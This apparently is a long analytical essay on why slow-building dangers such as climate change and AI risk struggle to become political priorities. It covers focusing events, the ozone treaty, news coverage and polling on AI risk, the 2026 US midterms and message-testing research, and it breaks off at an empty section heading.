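Political scientists call a disaster that draws attention to a wider problem a focusing event. John Kingdon, who popularised the term, defined it broadly to include "a powerful symbol that catches on" and a policymaker's personal experience, as quoted in *During Disaster* (2021). Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The timing matters because it gives officials and lobbyists no head start in deciding how to present the problem.

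In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Changing the law is harder because interest groups compete to widen the debate or contain it. Change is easier when someone already has a solution. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months, having argued about similar bills for more than a decade.

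Most disasters don't lead to prevention. Healy and Malhotra found that damage in a county had no significant effect on preparedness spending there. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, was an exception. In January of that year, experts had called the flood defences in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but the state didn't act on a large scale until after Katrina. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. Most voters in Los Angeles County supported it, though the county would gain little from it directly.

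Attention to flood defences faded quickly even in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed and some repairs had taken place, so the real decline was probably smaller. The federal government had also begun improving the city's levees after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, and planned to finish in 1978. It postponed the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina arrived.

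Focusing events are even less reliable for a slow-building risk, because governments can treat each disaster as a local problem. Scheduled events may draw attention to climate change instead, though attention in Congress does not by itself produce a law. Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011), in *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969–2005*, found that high-profile international events, climate indicators and new science generally increased attention in the US media and Congress, though the effects differed between the two.

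### Why policy stands still and then jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a broader explanation in 1993, called punctuated equilibrium, in which policy in most fields barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. They attributed the periods of little change to "policy monopolies", which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as controlling both how people define an issue and which institutions decide it.

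US nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s, a small group of officials, members of Congress and companies ran nuclear policy, and most people saw nuclear power as a technical matter and expected it to provide cheap energy. Critics later redefined it as a safety issue and took it to courts, licensing hearings and state regulators, which the original group didn't control. Each defeat for the industry encouraged more opponents to join in. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so policy can change sharply without a disaster.

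The theory gives some hope to people who warn of slow dangers, since a government may still act after years of inaction. But it is much better at describing the pattern than at predicting when a sudden change in policy will come. A government that waits for such a change may also act too late, or rush to adopt whatever proposal is available.

### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best-known case in which governments did act on a gradual danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Although nobody had yet observed this, many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them.

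So a warning was enough to produce limited action. Companies went on using CFCs in refrigeration and foam, and many other countries did less. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

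The ozone hole's role as a focusing event is disputed. When negotiators met in Montreal in 1987, scientists hadn't yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later played down its influence on the talks. It probably did more to speed up later action on CFCs. In 1990, when the cause was much clearer, governments agreed to phase them out completely.

The CFC producers, who would normally have blocked preventive limits, also had reasons to accept them. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest, publicly supported international limits in 1986. American producers had already lost most of the aerosol market and feared that the United States would impose further rules on them alone, so a treaty that also bound their foreign rivals had some appeal.

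The benefits of cutting CFCs were easier to appreciate than those of most environmental rules, because a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, for the United States, the benefits would be many times the cost even if no other country took part. The treaty gave other countries reasons to join by restricting CFC trade with those that stayed out and allowing developing countries ten extra years to comply. From 1990, a fund also helped developing countries pay for compliance. Governments could start with a modest cut and deepen it as the science improved and substitutes appeared.

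Olson and Rejeski don't count ozone depletion as a slow threat, because they think it emerged "fairly rapidly". That is debatable, since 13 years passed between the first warning and the treaty. If researchers call a danger fast once governments have dealt with it, governments will always seem unable to deal with slow ones.

We can't tell from one success which of these conditions was essential, because they all occurred together. But climate change lacks several of them. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs, and a country that cuts emissions on its own gets only a small share of the benefit. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, which could make limits on AI easier to enforce than limits on fossil fuels. But the AI industry also has political influence, and its companies don't have a safer product ready that would earn them as much as the one regulators might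 restrict.

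## Which AI stories become news

AI gives newsrooms many more events tied to a specific date than a warming climate does, because companies launch models, families file lawsuits and parliaments vote on rules. Coverage of AI's risks has grown quickly. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) found that, among 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles, the share containing at least one term about AI and at least one about risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with especially sharp growth after 2022.

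FAIR found the words "climate change" in 1.3% of American online news items in 2025, but this figure isn't really comparable with Shen's, because Shen searched one business newspaper for dozens of terms, while FAIR searched 248 outlets for a single phrase. Shen's search would count an article about a chipmaker's profits as AI-risk news if it happened to use one of the risk terms. As more articles mention AI for any reason, more will contain such a term by chance, so the 25-fold rise probably exaggerates the growth in reporting about danger. Even so, newspapers clearly don't ignore AI risk.

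Researchers know much less about how this coverage affects opinion. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which only about eight (3.2%) analysed news media.

### Which dangers the articles name

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the broadest count. It covers English-language articles about AI published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to classify 42,853 articles, and it identified 16,312 as describing at least one harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

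| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Invasion of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

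The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can name several risks. Less than 3% of the 42,853 articles named an existential risk. It's hard to judge whether that is too much or too little. Our World in Data could compare coverage of diseases with the number of people they kill, but there is no death toll for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

The shares are also approximate. In a few categories, more than a third of GPT-4o's labels differed from the researchers' own, usually because the model assigned another plausible category. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles on their final list, often because of paywalls, and had none from Latin America.

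Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the European articles and 6.7% of the North American ones. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning outlets (9.1% against 6.8%) and mentioned environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%).

The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used 12,385 articles from the same period and sorted the harms with a list of seven risk categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The shares for three of the categories were:

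| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Outlets can mean different things by the same risk. In the United States, 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets named discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9% from left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets often meant bias against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police arrested because of a facial recognition error. A failure of AI safety appeared in 20.0% of American articles. Left-leaning outlets tended to use it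 to mean chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones systems that could wipe out humanity.

In the six countries, the least common category was people's interactions with AI, including over-reliance and unsafe use, at 9.3% of articles. Both samples end in October 2024, ten months before a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide made that kind of harm a major story. The ranking of risks in the news can evidently change fast, so these shares may not describe coverage in late 2026.

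Shen's data, which run to the end of 2025, suggest that coverage of dangerous AI systems was still sporadic. Shen used software to find recurring topics in the *Wall Street Journal* articles and match them to the same MIT list. This produced a daily measure of coverage for privacy, misinformation, malicious use and socioeconomic harm, but not for AI system safety. However, the matching was automatic, and an article about another topic could still contain a warning about losing control of AI.

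Coverage of AI is also less negative than its critics often suppose. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) analysed 8,924 articles about AI from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They had two language models rate each article's tone. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13–15% elsewhere. But in the same North American outlets, about 41% of articles not mainly about AI were negative, so journalists there seem to have treated AI more gently than other subjects.

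North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to convey a cautionary lesson. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because some articles will have been negative because they reported something dangerous about AI.

### A warning, a lawsuit and a trend

Three stories from recent years show how the usual news values apply to AI. The first began on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. No accident or discovery had prompted the warning, but its signatories were famous. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named four of them in its first sentence: the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads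 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) covered the statement in the *New York Times* the same day, and CNN (2023) told readers of its media newsletter that a warning could hardly be more urgent. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the statement was short because the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message".

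A one-sentence statement makes a good headline but gives reporters little to follow up. They could still look into the signatories' motives. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused the industry of pointing at a monster to distract people from its own practices.

The second story was a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His death became international news four months later, in late August, when his parents sued OpenAI, which has denied responsibility. The court filing gave newsrooms a new event to report, and a lawsuit keeps producing more of them. Three weeks after the filing, Raine's father testified to a US Senate subcommittee.

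The third is METR's finding that the length of tasks AI systems can complete keeps doubling. Like falling groundwater, this trend gives an editor no reason to run the story today rather than another day.

| What editors look for | Extinction statement | Raine lawsuit | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | The day of its release | The court filing | None, unless somebody publishes a report |
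| Famous or powerful people | Leading scientists and executives | A well-known company | None |
| An individual at the centre | No | A teenager and his parents | No |
| Harm | Predicted | A death | None directly |
| Surprise | Developers warned about their own product | A popular chatbot stood accused over a death | Little, if each result fits the trend |

None of these content analyses includes a count of stories about AI's growing capabilities, so it's only a plausible guess that such stories are rare. Readers do hear about the trend indirectly through news of product launches, much as they hear about climate change through news of heatwaves. Writers can also turn a trend into a story by adding dates and characters. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that described rapid AI progress month by month, attracted media attention, though Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that it influenced the public.

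### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends to compare public responses to these kinds of story from August 2021 to September 2025. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out in May 2023, but were still very low. The UK's AI Safety Summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, when news outlets reported on the deaths of a Belgian man, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer and Raine. The last jump matters most to their argument because searches for "AI regulation" rose with it, after years near zero.

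Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that stories of concrete harm can create interest in regulation where warnings of extinction can't. The timing supports this conclusion, but the Google Trends graph is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows searches relative to its highest point. If "AI suicide" reached 100 and "AI extinction" reached 3, the line for "AI extinction" would look almost flat even if it represented many thousands of searches.

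The three phrases also don't measure interest equally well. Someone who hears that a chatbot may have contributed to a boy's death will probably search for "AI suicide" to find out what happened. But people who hear about a one-sentence warning already know most of what it said, and might search for Hinton's name to learn more.

Searches for "AI extinction" also rose in August 2025, though the Raine case had nothing to do with extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues treat this as a side effect of the larger story. But a general surge of interest in AI, or a change in how Google compiled its figures, could have raised all three lines on the graph. In the same week, 44 US attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety, which could have prompted searches for news about regulation regardless of the lawsuit. Still, nothing in the graph suggests that a story about present harm made people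 less curious about extinction.

### The dispute over AI journalism

Journalists disagree about whether the press plays down the danger from AI or exaggerates it. Hashim's *The media reckons with AGI* argued in December 2024 that newsrooms were about to repeat their early failure on climate change. When the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that people were warming the planet, journalists responded with decades of "both-sidesism". Hashim thought many journalists were making the same mistake by dismissing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, as science fiction or a marketing stunt.

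The comparison is only partly convincing. The first peak in climate coverage that Hulme identified began the year after Hansen's warning, so newspapers didn't ignore it. Hashim's complaint is mainly that they gave sceptics too much weight, which a count of articles can't measure. Scientists also agree far more about the causes of global warming than AI researchers do about the chance of extinction, so quoting a sceptic about extinction is less misleading than quoting one about climate change. Hashim's warning about AGI has held up well. AI systems now complete some tasks that would take an expert more than three working days, so it is hard to dismiss AGI as a sales pitch.

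Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the press published too many predictions of doom because they attract readers. A *Guardian* journalist reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as a companion article on best cases. A *Financial Times* essay about "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story on the day it appeared. Freethink also objects that reporters rarely mention who funds the warnings. The billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, for example, have funded many of the organisations concerned with existential risk.

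Those examples are all hits, and nobody has counted the frightening articles that flopped. In the Upworthy experiments, fearful words reduced clicks. The 7% share for existential risk also makes it unlikely that such stories crowded out the rest over the whole period, though they may have come close in mid-2023, when *Time* put "The end of humanity" on its cover. Freethink's request for more context is reasonable and applies equally to optimists whose companies sell AI. Hashim has an interest too, as an employee of Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI. But readers still have to judge whether a prediction is right, even when they know who paid for it.

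Other critics think the companies decide what becomes news. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the researcher Felix Simon says that journalists concentrate on big model releases and often accept developers' claims without much scrutiny. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, says "What is missing is follow-up reporting" on questions such as whether a product worked or whether anybody adopted it. By the time a reporter could answer these questions, there is another launch to cover. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) traces hype partly to journalism's routines and partly to the promises of the technology elite.

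Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* suggests how concentrated the coverage is. The media-monitoring company analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies, compared with 4% for Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received a third of the coverage of AI leaders. These figures don't prove that OpenAI controls the agenda, because it makes the best-known chatbot and articles about the Raine lawsuit are also coverage of OpenAI.

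The complaint about company announcements fits the evidence best, at least for ordinary weeks. Many of the other stories follow government actions. Shen found that the main peaks in the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage of AI and misinformation mostly coincided with policy news, including the passage of the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. The extinction statement also partly fits the complaint about company announcements, because heads of AI companies were among those who signed it.

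### What the search for events leaves out

Newsrooms' preference for events strongly affects which AI risks people see and when, though it doesn't hide AI risk altogether. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) said that extinction risk had been prominent a few years earlier and that people had since "moved on". None of the content analyses shows whether coverage of extinction fell, but Shen's figures show that total coverage of AI risk kept growing. If coverage of extinction did fall, other AI risks replaced it in the news while AI systems became more capable.

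AI had plenty of newsworthy moments in 2026. In February, *What the 'AI inflection point' means for journalism* (2026) said that AI had reached a new level of mainstream attention, partly because of a panic over Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and competing Super Bowl advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 27 February the US government took action against Anthropic. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* discusses that dispute and a June proposal for enforcing and monitoring an optional pause in AI development. Only the June proposal was directly about the risk of losing control of AI, and it too reached the public as an announcement.

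Even a specific event with victims can get little coverage. In July 2026 a Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. People had sent the drone there, but an onboard chip chose the final target. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) complains that, after the *New York Times* reported the attack, it got only a few paragraphs elsewhere. It contrasts this with the 156 articles that British media ran about hosepipe bans in one weekend, by the columnist's admittedly unscientific count. A hosepipe ban also has an immediate effect on what people in Britain can do in their gardens, whereas the drone strike was one of many attacks in a distant war. The strike was important because of what it suggested about future weapons, the part of a story that newsrooms find hardest to report as an event.

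Harms that build up gradually, such as the isolation that chatbots may cause, are even easier to miss. Newspapers are likely to report them only when a case ends in a death or a lawsuit. Readers may then overestimate how often chatbots contribute to suicides and never hear about the milder harm, which could affect far more people.

The most extreme risks produce few events to report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the evidence about catastrophic risk comes mainly from expert assessments and tests of what AI systems can do. The public therefore depends on somebody announcing the results, and AI companies decide when to announce many of them. If the companies published fewer results, coverage could fall even if the danger stayed the same.

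Incident databases only partly make up for this. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which supplies that report's incident figures, finds incidents through news stories, so any that no newsroom covers will probably be missing from the database.

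## What low priority means for public support for AI safety work

Newspapers now write about AI's dangers regularly, and many Americans believe the worst of them without ranking AI among the country's main issues. The Argument, an American political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters did the first without the second. The other figures follow by subtraction:

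| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| **Total** | **6%** | **94%** | **100%** |

Among voters who expect AI to cause human extinction, about 7% (2 ÷ 27) put AI in their top two priorities, compared with about 5% (4 ÷ 73) of other voters. Expecting extinction apparently makes voters hardly more likely to prioritise AI.

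That comparison is unreliable because the 2% is a small difference between two figures published as whole percentages. Rounding alone means the true value could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. Voters who expect extinction would be about three times as likely as others to prioritise AI if it were 3% (10.9% against 3.4%), but only half as likely if it were 1% (3.8% against 7.5%). Anywhere in that range, at least 89% of those who expect extinction left AI out of their top two.

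The headline's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter who ranks AI third may still care about it. Some respondents may also have called extinction likely without thinking about it much. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their lives. In the same poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This fits Jain's explanation, but a better test would be whether software engineers rank AI higher than people in other jobs do.

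### Concern, support and priority in autumn 2026

AI was much more prominent by the autumn. In September the heads of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, and President Trump denounced what he called a conspiracy against AI. Pollsters repeatedly asked about AI.

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from late September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

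Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The university's Brian O'Neill said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

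*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five polls of randomly recruited respondents, because a single poll can mislead. Wording affected the answers, and 37% chose a middle option when Pew offered one. But negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five polls, and strong feelings were mostly negative. In an October Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

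Questions that ask people to choose among issues give a very different picture. Two articles in Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, collected several of them: Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

| What the poll measured | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% |
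| Concern | At least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity" | 63% |
| Policy support | Favours independent safety standards (Quinnipiac) | 86% |
| Policy support | Would slow AI down even if China gets ahead | 60% |
| Priority | AI is the most important problem facing the US (Reuters/Ipsos) | 3% |
| Priority | AI or data centres matter most to my vote (*New York Times*/Siena) | under 0.5% |

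The 27% in The Argument's poll and the 63% here are at least partly compatible, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five could call the risk moderate and also call the outcome unlikely.

Hashim and colleagues call AI's ranking remarkable for an issue that affected almost nobody's vote in 2024. In the *New York Times*/Siena poll of battleground states, AI placed above crime, gun policy and racism. It had risen far from a low base, but ranks near the bottom of such a list are unstable because a few answers can move an issue several places. In a poll of 1,500 people, 0.5% is seven or eight respondents. The same poll's national edition put AI joint 19th, and another put it 22nd. The economy came first nationally with 22%.

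Concern has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Climate opinion in the United States also split along party lines, which has made climate laws harder to pass. In the AP-NORC poll, however, Democrats and Republicans still gave similar answers about keeping AI under human control.

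### Opinion outside the United States

American polls are a poor guide to the rest of the world. A Gallup study of 37 countries found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Fear for the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI daily, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). If people feared AI simply because it was unfamiliar, those in countries with heavy use should have been less worried.

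AI is also a low priority outside the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, yet 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

People who feel positive about AI can also want rules for it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Eurobarometer survey in which over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robotics in the workplace favourably, and 84% said workplace AI needed careful management. Where people hold both views, a campaign for safety rules would not first have to convince them that AI is bad.

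### Quiet politics

Even 86% support may not be enough to pass a law, because a senator can gain votes by opposing it if few of its supporters would change their vote over it. Suppose her state has a million voters, of whom 860,000 favour independent safety standards but only 5,000 would change their vote over them. If she opposes the standards and an industry group then spends enough on advertisements about the cost of living to win her 20,000 votes, she gains more votes than she loses.

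In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper described a less visible way for organised interests to prevail. He studied the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules affected many jobs, but the public rarely paid attention to them, so politicians had little reason to master the subject. They deferred to company managers, who understood it and had the staff to lobby on every detail. Managers therefore usually got the rules they wanted. When an issue became prominent, as executive pay did, politicians could win votes by defying business, and expertise counted for less.

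In Culpepper's account, expertise and lobbying gave managers more influence than campaign donations did. AI companies have all three. They know far more about their unreleased models than any legislator does. In one quarter, apparently the third of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates it considers "pro-AI", had raised more than $50 million by early 2026, Transformer reported.

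Quiet politics would explain how lawmakers could adopt weak AI rules that few voters want. The public might never learn whether a law requires a company to test a model before its release or merely to publish a policy on testing. A poll question about "safety standards" covers both requirements, so companies can endorse such standards and still fight over how the law defines them.

But AI fits the theory less well than takeover law does, because the AI industry is divided over regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which raises money for the AI safety side (Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*). Lawmakers can therefore find technical experts and donors who want stricter rules.

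Industry has also lost a major fight while AI was a low priority. In mid-2025 the US Senate considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a critic of the plan, announced a compromise with its sponsor, Ted Cruz. She abandoned it less than 24 hours later and the moratorium failed, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. State officials and child-safety groups had organised against the moratorium, even if voters weren't paying attention. Low public priority helps organised groups, which can include the industry's opponents.

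Voters who do care about AI also have difficulty knowing which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

### The 2026 midterms as a test

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI was a common campaign topic. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and commentators disagreed about AI's effect on the result.

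*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, called AI "a newly prominent issue". Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The firm sells advice to companies facing investigations, so it has some reason to emphasise that prospect.

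Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI hadn't decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. This doesn't necessarily conflict with WilmerHale's account, which described what candidates talked about rather than what decided votes. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, took a position in between, arguing that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

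Candidates' spending is the best evidence that AI mattered. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or state governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, which cost an estimated $60 million. It found only two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, but it reasonably argues that political campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so more than a hundred of them must have seen some promise in this one.

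That promise may have had little to do with AI itself. The most common theme in the advertisements tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. An advertisement about a senator who gave tax breaks to a data centre, for example, is partly about AI and partly about tax breaks. Some advertisements addressed the dangers of AI more directly, including one in Montana that featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

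The ballot measures are clearer evidence, because voters were deciding a single question. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counted 41 measures on data centres, 40 of which went against the data centres. Voters will evidently act on AI when the ballot question is about something being built nearby. However, these votes were held where data centres were already controversial, and they don't show what the same voters think about testing advanced models.

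A small group of voters could still decide an election if they cared enough about AI. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political funds for AI safety, told followers that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". In a House district with 300,000 voters, 1% is 3,000 people. If they would otherwise have divided evenly, but instead vote on AI alone and split two to one for the candidate who wants stricter rules, that candidate gains a net 1,000 votes. That would decide only a very close race.

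The landslide also makes the funds' results hard to interpret. Hashim reported that AI safety funds "won big" while Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it had entered, in South Carolina. But a fund that backed Democrats in 2026 would have done well whatever its cause, and one lost race is weak evidence about a strategy. The results may still influence politicians, and Hashim expected members of Congress to fear industry money less.

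Representative Lori Trahan went further than any of these analysts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), arguing that voters had backed limits on AI and that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The polls support the claim that voters want rules, but not that they voted for that reason.

Even so, Hashim thought Congress would probably pass tough safety standards in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four or five Republicans, and Trump would have to sign. If that happens, Congress will have passed a major law on an issue that under 1% of voters put first, because the party that won on other issues also wanted to act on this one.

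### Testing messages about AI

Campaigners who want voters to give AI higher priority have to choose what to tell them. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

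They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times in all. A simple way to score the results is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

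A message that 1,200 people picked as most compelling and 500 as least compelling would score (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. Forced choices have an advantage over ratings because respondents can't call every message very persuasive.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, and even people without children ranked that theme second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's summary puts it last "across all demographics", but the detailed results place it fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

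Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their test only compared six themes with each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out around zero and some theme must come last. The ranking would look the same whether all six themes would bring people to a town hall or none would. To find out whether a message about extinction works at all, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no message.

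Three messages also cover only a few of the ways to describe a risk. One unpopular sentence, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Extinction might have done better with different wording. The respondents came from commercial online panels with demographic quotas, rather than from the random samples that Roser insisted on.

People also may not act politically on a message they find compelling. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but seldom connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who responds to a message about automation by taking an evening course has taken it seriously without doing anything for AI regulation. An experiment that emailed different messages to randomly chosen people and counted the letters they sent to Congress would be far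 more informative.

Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, and another works for the agency Blue State. They have a strategy to promote, but they also say the early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they would presumably have been happy to find that such warnings worked on everyone else.

They also propose concentrating on the easiest people to convince. They sorted the respondents in the five-country survey into 20 groups based on answers to 15 questions, and recommended two that they named "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians". They chose these groups partly because members were more worried about AI and more inclined to take part in civic life, so it is no surprise that the groups look receptive. Whether a campaign could persuade them remains untested.

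### The case for naming extinction

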